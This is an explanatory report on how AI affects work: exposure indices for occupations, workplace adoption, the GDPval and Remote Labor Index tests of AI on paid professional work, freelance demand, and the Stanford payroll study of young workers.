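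Anthropic also does not know the occupation of the person making a request. When a manager asks Claude for a short program, the request is counted as a programmer's task. This appears to happen often. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of Claude users, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

### Programmers first, cooks last

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come next, largely because companies route their work through the API. Data entry keyers score 67%, and financial analysts are also near the top. Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils AI Exposure Index, Putting Programmers at Highest Automation Risk* adds medical record specialists to the list, along with market research and marketing specialists.

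At the other end, 30% of US workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Most occupations score low. The average is 8%, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, so at most a quarter of occupations can score 32% or higher.

Feasible use is far more extensive. These are the rounded shares of work that the 2023 scores class as feasible, from Massenkoff and McCrory for computing and office support and from Euronews (2026) for the other groups:

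| Occupational group | Feasible |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94% |
| Management | 91% |
| Office support | 90% |
| Law | 89% |
| Architecture and engineering | 85% |
| Arts and media | 84% |
| Life and social sciences | 77% |
| Sales | 62% |
| Education and libraries | 62% |
| Healthcare practice | 60% |
| Social services | 51% |

Claude covered only 33% of computer and mathematical work, the group in which people use it most heavily. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute such gaps between potential and actual use to the limits of the models and to slow adoption, which can result from laws, missing software or the need for a person to check the output. For example, GPT-4 gave the highest exposure score to authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies. A language model could plausibly speed up this work, but Massenkoff and McCrory did not observe Claude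 doing it.

Cost can create an even wider gap between what machines can do and what employers use them for. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. This forecast doesn't apply to office work, because language models need no new machine for each worker, but it shows that feasibility scores can be a poor guide to what employers will do.

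The workers most exposed to AI are better paid and better educated than the least exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had zero exposure, using survey data from just before the release of ChatGPT. The exposed group earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. They were also older, 16 percentage points more likely to be women, and almost twice as likely to be Asian. Much of this reflects the difference between office work and work in kitchens or garages, since the comparison leaves out everyone in the middle. By contrast, the workers most exposed to robots are more likely to be men with less education and lower pay.

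An average for the top quarter also combines people with very different prospects. It groups financial analysts with data entry keyers, whose main task people already automate.

In June 2026 Anthropic compared observed exposure with survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users on how much of their work AI could already do entirely on its own. Their estimates were higher than observed exposure but lower than the 2023 scores, and they tended to be higher in occupations that scored higher on those two measures. Nearly six in ten expected the share to grow within a year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work by then. People in the most and least exposed occupations expected about the same increase. If they are right, the scores would rise but the ranking of occupations would stay much the same.

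These answers are better evidence of which occupations are most exposed than of how exposed they are. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing, which accounts for 4% of US employment, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also excluded people who rarely used Claude. Enthusiasts may overrate what AI can do, but they know its abilities better than people who have never tried it.

### Where the rankings agree

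Other researchers score exposure differently. Felten and co-authors (2021) rated how closely advances in AI applications, such as image recognition and language modeling, relate to human abilities, such as oral comprehension, then looked at which abilities each occupation needs. Microsoft researchers (Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) matched conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to the activities in each job. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, scores tasks by how far generative AI could automate them.

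*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* compares seven measures of exposure, including one of its own, and finds that they differ markedly. In the measures published since 2020, however, exposure tends to rise with pay and job complexity. Averaging five of them, the paper finds that healthcare practice offers the best combination of high pay and low exposure.

Analysts rank high on nearly every list of exposed occupations. Felten et al. put budget analysts near the top, and Anthropic puts financial analysts there. When Mouchel et al. gave AI models recent evidence about each task, exposure shifted further toward legal, financial and analytical work. Accountants also rank high in Felten et al., as they did in Frey and Osborne's 2013 study.

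The ILO ranks clerical work first for exposure, Microsoft's researchers find high scores in office support, and 90% of clerical work is rated feasible for AI in the 2023 scores. But Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank low on current use of AI. Data entry keyers are an exception, perhaps because a company can automate their work through the API without keyers using a chatbot. Other clerks depend on their employer's own systems, which a general chatbot may be unable to reach.

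AI could feasibly do 89% of the work in the legal group, though it can't represent clients in court. Claude data probably understate lawyers' use of AI because, as Mouchel and colleagues note, legal professionals rely on specialized services that don't appear in Anthropic's records. A low score for lawyers may therefore reflect their choice of software more than how much of their work AI does.

Teachers rank lower in task-based scores because, as Massenkoff and McCrory put it, AI can grade homework but not manage a classroom. University teachers do much less classroom management, and Felten and co-authors rate those in several subjects as highly exposed. Exposure therefore differs between schools and universities, which a single figure for education does not show.

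The measures disagree most about managers. Their group has the second-highest feasible share, at 91%, and managers use Claude often, but few Claude sessions involve management tasks. In Anthropic's survey, many respondents, especially experienced ones, said AI cannot exercise judgment or manage people. AI can easily speed up a manager's written reports, but O\*NET task descriptions may cover little of the authority and trust that the work also requires.

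These differences matter less for studying large groups of workers than for assessing a single occupation. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025), a Washington think tank, analyzed the labor market with five exposure measures from four papers and got similar results with all of them. Measures that disagree about individual occupations can still put roughly the same people into a large group of "exposed" workers. But for someone choosing a career, who needs the score of one occupation, the choice of measure can change the answer.

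### Why equally exposed workplaces differ

Two offices with the same tasks can use AI to very different extents. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, drawn from face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. In 2024, 12% of them used generative AI in their jobs, and national figures ranged from under 3% to about a quarter.

Workers in more exposed occupations were much more likely to use AI. The effect of exposure was stronger among people with higher education, in jobs with more analysis and problem-solving, and where employees had a say in how their workplace was organized. Workplace size and the amount of routine in the job made no clear difference. The link between exposure and use was also stronger in countries where more people regularly used computers at work and where employers provided more training.

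Henseke's explanation is that AI is cheap to obtain but takes effort to use well. Workers have to learn to instruct it, judge its results and fit it into their routines. More educated workers may find this easier, and those with more influence over their work have more freedom to experiment. Someone who must follow a fixed procedure has little room to try a chatbot, even if AI could do most of the procedure.

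Studies in individual countries also suggest that employers affect how much workers use AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that encouragement from employers substantially raised AI use, while restrictions limited it. The most common reason people in exposed occupations gave for not using ChatGPT was that they felt they needed training. Bick and colleagues conclude that differences in demographics, types of firm and encouragement by employers account for most of the gap in AI use between the US and Europe, and that better-managed firms encourage AI use more.

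Henseke gives more weight to workers' own skills and influence, which fits German evidence that employees often adopt AI informally. The date of his survey may explain part of this difference, because most interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when few employers had had time to buy AI tools and train people to use them. Bick and colleagues found that the share of US workers using generative AI has since grown, from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026.

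Women in Europe were less likely than men to use AI, and the gap was largest in the most exposed occupations. In the Danish study, women in eleven exposed occupations were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work, and the gap remained between colleagues with similar tasks at the same workplace. Women are more likely to hold exposed jobs but less likely to be gaining experience with AI, which could put them at a disadvantage if employers come to prefer people who know how to use it.

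Henseke also found no clear effect of AI on whether workers said that new technology had added or removed tasks in their jobs. The survey's questions covered technology in general, and many people had only begun to use AI in early 2024, so the survey could easily have missed small changes.

This evidence is relevant to the dispute between Amodei and his critics because it suggests that better models alone will not close the gap between feasible and actual use. Training, management and workplace rules change more slowly than software. But AI agents that need less skillful instructions would lower one of the barriers Henseke describes, and an employer who automates a task through an API does not need the employees' cooperation.

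### What exposure predicts about jobs

Exposure scores are a fairly good guide to who uses AI, but their link to employment is much weaker. Massenkoff and McCrory compared their scores with BLS projections for 2024 to 2034 and found that projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. At that rate, an occupation with a score of 75%, the same as programmers, would be projected to grow 4.5 points less over the decade than one with a score of zero, or less than half a point a year. The 2023 scores alone showed no such link.

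Massenkoff and McCrory treat this as partial validation, but it shows only that their measure agrees slightly with another forecast. They note that past BLS projections usually got the direction right but added little to a simple extension of earlier trends. The BLS analysts may also have noticed the visible uses of AI, in programming and customer service, that drive Anthropic's scores. Actual employment would be a better test, and their paper found no clear effect on unemployment.

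An earlier estimate about offshoring gives another reason for caution. In 2009 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that companies could move roughly a quarter of US jobs abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs had seen healthy employment growth, according to Massenkoff and McCrory. Like an exposure score, Blinder's measure described what was possible, but employers' decisions depended on much more than that.

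The offshoring case gives no reason to expect AI to have equally small effects. People can lose their jobs to offshoring even while their occupation grows, because it might have grown faster without offshoring. AI's abilities are also improving quickly, and a company that uses software does not have to find, train and manage staff in another country.

Even if exposed occupations start to shrink, AI may not be the reason. Brookings lists other features that could go together with exposure, including excessive hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work and exposure to tariffs. Lambert and Schindler, whose study covers four English-speaking countries, found a correlation of 0.7 between jobs that people can do remotely and jobs that generative AI can do. A difference in employment between programmers and cooks could therefore be due to remote work rather than AI.

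### One company's customers

Relying on Claude data is also a problem because Claude's customers are not typical workers. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the ten most common tasks, most of them related to coding, made up 24% of sampled conversations on its chatbot. Programmers may rank first partly because Claude is popular with them. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Microsoft's researchers also found high scores for computing jobs with a different chatbot, but the size of the programmers' lead is uncertain.

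Yin and Ogut (2026) study the bias in exposure measures of this kind. Their estimates shrank by 42–93% when they reweighted the data to match the mix of occupations in US employment. They conclude that the bias is a more direct reflection of AI helping the people who use it than of AI replacing workers across the economy.

Adding the 2023 scores to the usage data does not solve this problem, and it makes the combined measure depend on those scores. A task with a 2023 score of 0 cannot count as covered, however often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a paper on working conditions and AI exposure, argues that a hybrid score of this kind therefore can't serve as independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

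### Scores that age

GPT-4 rated the tasks for a model that could process at most 2,000 words at a time and had no information about recent events. Current systems browse the web, work in ordinary office software and carry out long tasks on their own. Some tasks that scored 0 in 2023 are now feasible for AI, and some that scored 0.5 no longer need extra software. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the scores need updating, but economists were still using them in 2026.

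To test what an update would change, Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models with publicly available weights rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs, assuming a 2026 system. They also gave the models recent news and research and a description of working conditions in each occupation. In the main version, they then combined the ratings to match observed Claude use as closely as possible.

The largest difference from the 2023 scores came from tasks that need extra software, and no data can settle how much these tasks should count toward exposure. Eloundou and co-authors gave them half credit. In the claims coordinator example, theoretical exposure is 55% with no credit, 67.5% with half credit and 80% with full credit. Fewer workers are exposed under the new index than under the old one if these tasks get half credit, but more are if they get none.

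Mouchel and colleagues fitted their ratings to Claude data, but only 7.6% of the tasks they could match to those data had any observed exposure. The fitting therefore favors the most cautious of the seven models, so the lower count with half credit does not mean that AI has become less capable. For this reason, they also published a version without the fitting. One would expect the higher count for AI working without extra software after three years of progress, and it covers tasks that an office worker can already give to an ordinary chatbot.

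## AI tested on paid professional work

Exposure scores estimate which tasks AI could speed up. In two newer tests, AI systems do office work and people compare the results with a professional's. GDPval comes from OpenAI, which sells some of the models tested. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but produced acceptable work for only 6.3% of RLI projects.

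### GDPval: single tasks from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants, nurses and film editors. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, and are the occupations in each sector with the highest total earnings, among those where at least 60% of tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product. The published scores cover 220 of these tasks, which take a median of five hours and are worth a median of about $175 in wages.

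Other professionals from the same occupation compare the unlabeled AI and human products. Each comparison takes over an hour. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. They could sometimes guess which product came from AI, for example because Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name.

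The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* web page, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes the full text of one task. An audio technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plot, which shows each venue where to put the equipment. The request describes five musicians, their instruments and what each wants to hear. The finished plot needs six numbered inputs (four microphones, an accordion and an acoustic guitar) and seven outputs (five floor monitors and two in-ear feeds). Stage right, which is the performers' right, has to appear on the left of the page, or the plot will mirror the whole stage. The task takes care and some knowledge of the trade, but the request contains every fact the technician needs.

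Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, from September 2025, with 47.6% wins or ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI has since launched stronger models without publishing this score for them. Its *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, gives only a rating that compares models with one another, and the tables in its *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, include no GDPval result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) calls the omission odd, because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

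The ratings suggest further progress. GPT-5.6 Sol was 254 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which on the usual scale means graders would prefer its work about 81% of the time. By late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' ranking, though its lead over models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot was within the margin of error. The newest models would therefore probably score above 84.9% against professionals, but the ranking includes no human work, so it can't show how far above.

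### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a large freelance platform, and bought past projects from them for an average of $41 each, including the brief, the input files and the finished product. After screening, the test had 240 projects, most of them from these freelancers, in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The median project had originally taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 28.9 hours and $633.

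An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to deliver everything the client ordered. Three evaluators then vote on whether a "reasonable client" would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Unlike GDPval's graders, they know which version is the professional's, and spent only about 11 minutes on each evaluation.

Many of the failures were obvious, which is a good reason to trust the low scores. Nearly 18% of deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video where the client had ordered eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues describe the grading as highly reliable because evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject almost every project.

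The best agent in October 2025, a Chinese-founded product called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Most of the six were cheap, and together they made up 1.2% of the total price. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%. 凤凰网's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, and that its score would have been 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest.

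Some of this increase comes from a better setup. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it improved. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in computing, more than the average freelancer's price. Most attempts probably cost less, but AI may not be cheaper than a person for small projects.

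One architecture client supplied twelve files containing a scanned property plan, photos and measurements. The client wanted a floor plan with dimensions, options for arranging the furniture and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made this with an image generator. Its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Fable 5's floor plan and model were clearly better, though still not good enough for a client to accept.

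A client who looked only at GPT-5.5's picture might have paid for it. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge could also miss flaws, because it could not reliably open the files in professional software and inspect them. As a result, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did.

### Why the scores are so far apart

In the first results of the two tests, the best scores were 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI, a gap of 45 percentage points. A stricter pass mark in the RLI does not explain the gap, which would have been even wider if GDPval had counted all usable work as a pass. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its GDPval comparisons, but when experts took a second look at those losses, they rated only about 29% of them as bad or worse. Roughly 82% of its work was therefore at least usable.

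Project length is not a good explanation either. Success on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the RLI. AI still fails at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finishes in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours.

The number of parts that have to be right probably matters more. A typical GDPval task produces one file, whereas an architecture project fails if the images are wrong, even if the plan is correct. Suppose a project has 17 independent parts that must all be right. An AI that gets each part right 84.9% of the time would complete only 6% of such projects, about the same as GPT-5.5's score in the RLI. At 95% per part, it would complete 42%. Real parts aren't independent or equally hard, but the example shows how a model can do well on tasks and badly on projects, and how quickly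 its project results could improve.

This also helps to reconcile the jump in the RLI with the gradual progress found in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), because steady improvement on tasks can still produce a sudden increase in finished projects. In that study, experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of AI's performance on over 6,000 text tasks. The ratings showed AI improving steadily across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden leaps in particular ones.

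The RLI and GDPval also test different kinds of work. The RLI has a lot of 3D modeling, architecture, animation and video, which require software that AI agents have operated poorly. Even in 2025, agents did well on its report-writing and data visualization projects. Most lawyers, accountants and clerks produce documents and spreadsheets, so GDPval is closer to their daily work. Mazeika and colleagues accept that AI was near human level on such tasks, but they see this as evidence that it can help workers, not that it can do whole projects alone.

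The gap remains, at 79 points for GPT-5.5, though GDPval scores are approaching their ceiling. Newer models should do better on the RLI because they are much better at operating software. On AutomationBench, a test of multistep work in business applications, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has also released two successors to Fable 5.

Even so, the newest models don't yet meet every employer's standards. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute where Hong works (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is a single, demanding employer with specialized research work, so the result may not apply to other office work, such as payroll.

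### Freelance work since ChatGPT

AI still fails most freelance projects, but evidence from online platforms shows that demand for freelancers has fallen, especially for small and simple jobs.

An early study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), compared freelancers in writing-related occupations with those in less affected ones, before and after the release of ChatGPT. On the platform they studied, the writers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, so their average pay per job must also have fallen. Designers had similar losses after the release of AI image generators. A good record did not protect freelancers, and there were signs that the best ones lost more.

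The blog post *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a study in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. Freelancers' education, work history and client ratings also became about 8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while their hourly rates became more useful. If clients think AI can supply much of the skill, they have less reason to pay extra for an experienced writer.

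虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, cites a count by the data firm Vollna of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects posted in 2025. Postings fell by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. AI can't be responsible for all of this, because postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, and the whole market shrank by another 19.1% in the first half of 2026. The 20% drop in translation may partly reflect that general decline, and it does not measure the change in translators' earnings.

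Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the same half-year, ten percentage points more than the market. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, such as translating an ordinary document or designing a poster. More than half of the projects in the RLI cost less than that, yet AI fails most of them. Both findings can be true because a client doesn't always need work as good as a professional's. A shop owner may prefer a mediocre poster that is nearly free to a good one for $200, so a designer can lose a job to AI work that would count as a failure in the RLI.

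AI also creates freelance work. According to 虎嗅网, Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13%. Total income from these contracts therefore rose by about 65%, although it may not have gone to the people who lost writing jobs. Nearly half of the AI-related projects in IT and networking require expert-level experience. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, emphasizes that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies benefit from that message, and larger budgets for some projects don't make up for the loss of others.

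Some of the new work is repairing what AI has produced. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, relays a Guardian report that listings for such work are growing rapidly, but freelancers say clients offer low pay for it.

Freelancers may feel the effects before employees do. Their contracts end anyway, so a client can stop buying without dismissing anyone, giving notice, paying severance or persuading a manager. Freelancers also often sell a single task, such as one translation, whereas an employed translator may also manage suppliers, answer colleagues' questions and check terminology. If AI takes over the translation, the freelancer loses the whole sale but the employee loses only part of a job. Demand on freelance platforms can therefore be an early sign of which tasks customers will hand to AI, but it is likely to exaggerate how quickly employees will lose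 their jobs.

### Clients, unclear requests and the cost of errors

Both tests leave out much of the contact between people that professional work involves. The RLI has no projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and GDPval has no tasks that depend on communication, confidential personal data or an employer's own software. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk with a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right response. For such reasons, Brand and Burnham conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that even high scores would not mean AI can automate whole professions. The lack of contact can also lower AI's scores, since a client who could reply that the bathroom picture doesn't match the plan might get a better second version.

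Real requests are also less complete than the one for the stage plot. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing detail by cutting requests to an average of 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests and had trouble working out the missing context. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better at filling routine gaps and asks questions when the answer could change the result. That would reduce the problem, but the model would still lack an employee's knowledge of the firm.

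A win rate also counts every loss equally, although some errors do far more harm than others. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, for instance because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. At its loss rate, that is about 18 in every 1,000 deliverables. If the same share of GPT-5.5's losses were catastrophic, the number would be about five, because it loses much less often. An accountant who signs a client's tax return is responsible for such an error, so someone with the same expertise still has to check the AI's work.

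OpenAI's launch page for GDPval puts AI at roughly 100 times faster than experts, but this leaves out the checking. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate what happens when an expert tries the AI once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

Expected time = AI's time + checking time + (1 − w) × expert's time

Here w is the share of AI results that are good enough. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to check one. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes. Using that figure for later models too, and counting ties as good enough, gives these results:

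| Share good enough (w) | Expected time | Speed compared with the expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 175 minutes | 2.3 times |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from 2024, had a win rate of 12.5% and made the experts slower. The formula somewhat understates AI's benefit, because an expert can often repair a poor draft instead of starting again, and firms check human work too. But if every result needs a full check, even a perfect model makes the expert less than four times as fast. To gain more, a firm has to shorten or skip some checks, and it may then miss errors like the faked bathroom picture.

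## The Stanford study of young workers on US payrolls

The best-known evidence on hiring, which tests of AI on paid work don't measure, comes from the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). Their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follows millions of US workers on company payrolls from before the release of ChatGPT to June 2026. It finds no general loss of jobs, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in other occupations.

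The title refers to the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas, since young workers may be the first to feel an effect that later reaches others. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the August 2026 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". They do not claim to know how much of the gap is due to AI.

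### Payroll records and five groups of occupations

The records come from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers, about one in six. Brynjolfsson and colleagues keep only firms that appear in every month from January 2021, so that a firm changing its payroll provider isn't mistaken for hiring or layoffs. They count only full-time employees under 70, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million people a month. About 30% of the records have no job title, so where possible the researchers use the occupation the same worker had at another time.

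The main advantage of these data is their size. The previous version of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), included between 250,000 and 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month. The Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, reaches only 23 to 48 software developers of that age a month, so its estimates for groups this small often jump by 20% or more from one month to the next.

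To measure exposure, they use the scores that GPT-4 gave in 2023 and sort occupations into five groups. Each group has about the same number of occupations but not of workers, as the employment shares from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update of the results, show:

| Exposure group | Share of employment in the sample, November 2022 | Some of the largest occupations |
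|---|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | 6.4% | Cleaners, dishwashers, construction laborers |
| 2 | 13.7% | Nursing assistants, restaurant cooks, cashiers |
| 3 | 13.9% | Registered nurses, retail salespeople, truck drivers |
| 4 | 27.7% | Sales managers, lawyers, financial analysts |
| 5 (most exposed) | 38.3% | Customer service representatives, accountants, software developers |

The choice of exposure measure makes little difference to the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other measures, including Microsoft's, and employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell by 10–13% each time.

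### Where the 19% comes from

The paper presents six facts, and the first is that there is no sign of widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% from its November 2022 level in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

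The 19% is therefore partly a fall in exposed jobs and partly growth in other jobs, and the two may be connected. A graduate who can't find office work and becomes a nursing assistant lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in less exposed ones. In the extreme case where all the growth in less exposed jobs came from people who had failed to find exposed ones, the shortfall would be 11%.

The first two facts are compatible because the affected group is so small that its losses could easily go unnoticed in a national total. According to the dashboard, the firms employed about 4.6 million people in November 2022, of whom 7.4%, or 340,000, were aged 22 to 25. About 57% of these young workers, roughly 194,000, were in the two most exposed groups. A fall of 11% is about 21,000 jobs, and the shortfall of 19% is about 40,000, less than 1% of everyone in the sample.

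The third fact is that the gap keeps widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, when Amodei's original forecast runs out. That would be a severe loss, but less than the half of entry-level white-collar jobs he warned about. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no forecast.

The lower figures of 13%, from August 2025, and 16%, from November 2025, are not directly comparable with the 19% because they come from a stricter method. It compares workers in exposed and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month, so that a bad year for the whole firm does not affect the result.

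Results from the stricter method have become weaker. In the first version, the relative decline for the most exposed group was 11.7 log points (for small changes, a log point is close to one percent). In the August 2026 version, with the same rules for selecting firms, it is 5.3, which is not statistically significant. For the second most exposed group, the estimate rose slightly, from 10.5 to 12.8. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these estimates changed when they improved how they link ADP's occupation codes to the exposure scores and fill in missing codes. They now lead with the simple comparison because it needs no modeling choices, but it does less to rule out other causes.

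### Fewer hires, mainly where AI automates

The fourth fact is that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is falling behind because firms are hiring fewer of them, not because more of them are leaving. Since 2022, the share of workers leaving their firms has fallen in both the most and the least exposed groups. Among young workers, it fell at least as much in the most exposed group. It should have risen there if employers were dismissing junior staff to replace them with AI. Hiring also fell, and among young workers it fell more in exposed jobs than in others.

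This fits the order of events Amodei described to Axios, in which firms first stop opening new posts, and what human resources executives say about avoided hiring. But employers also hire less when they are merely nervous about the economy, so low hiring is weak evidence that AI is the cause.

The fifth fact is more specific to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, which Claude has sorted by type. Telling Claude to format a document counts as automation. Augmentation includes developing a marketing plan with Claude over several rounds, asking it how something works, or having it check finished work.

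They then compared employment growth across occupations, accounting for automation, augmentation and overall Claude use together. Where automated use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 9.8 percentage points less. The difference was 3.6 points for people aged 26 to 30 and not statistically significant for older groups. Augmentation had no clear link to young workers' employment. Among people aged 41 to 49, employment grew 2.4 points more where augmentation was one standard deviation higher. More recent Claude data give similar results, with employment growth 8.4 points lower for the youngest workers where automated use was higher by the same measure.

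A general slowdown does not easily explain why young people were hit hardest in the occupations where Claude users hand over whole tasks. But the classification is crude. Someone who asks for a complete draft and then rewrites it by hand counts as automating the work. Claude's users are also not typical of people in their occupations.

Geographic differences provide weaker support. In the states where people use Claude most, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by about 19%, and it fell least in the states with the lowest use. By region, the decline was 21% in the West and 7% in the South. Much of the technology industry is in the West, so the end of a tech hiring boom could produce the same pattern.

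The sixth fact is that pay has hardly reacted. Base salaries followed similar paths in exposed and less exposed occupations at every age. Average pay can mislead when firms hire fewer beginners, because the remaining workers are better paid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also looked separately at people who stayed with their firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but not especially for the young. Starting pay for young hires had no obvious link to exposure.

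Iscenko and Curto Millet, two of the study's critics, point out that one would normally expect AI to affect wages as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may be slow to change wages, or that AI removes simple tasks in some jobs and expert tasks in others. Autor and Thompson found that these two kinds of change have opposite effects on pay. The study's data also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in well-paid occupations exposed to AI.

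Young women have fared worse than young men. According to the dashboard, their employment in the most exposed group has shrunk by 4.5% a year since November 2022, compared with 2.5% for men. Women's employment also grew more slowly in the least exposed group, by 1.3% a year against 2.7% for men, so exposure is not the main reason for the gap within each group. But 43.8% of women work in the most exposed group, compared with 32.4% of men, so any effect of AI would reach a larger share of women.

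### Book knowledge and experience

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI might affect a 23-year-old accountant and not a 45-year-old one because the two supply different kinds of knowledge. A new graduate mostly offers codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and written procedures, such as the rules for recording a lease. Language models are good at this because they learn from text. An experienced accountant also has tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is rarely written down, such as a sense of which client's figures need a second look. AI can replace codified knowledge more easily, and it may make tacit knowledge more valuable.

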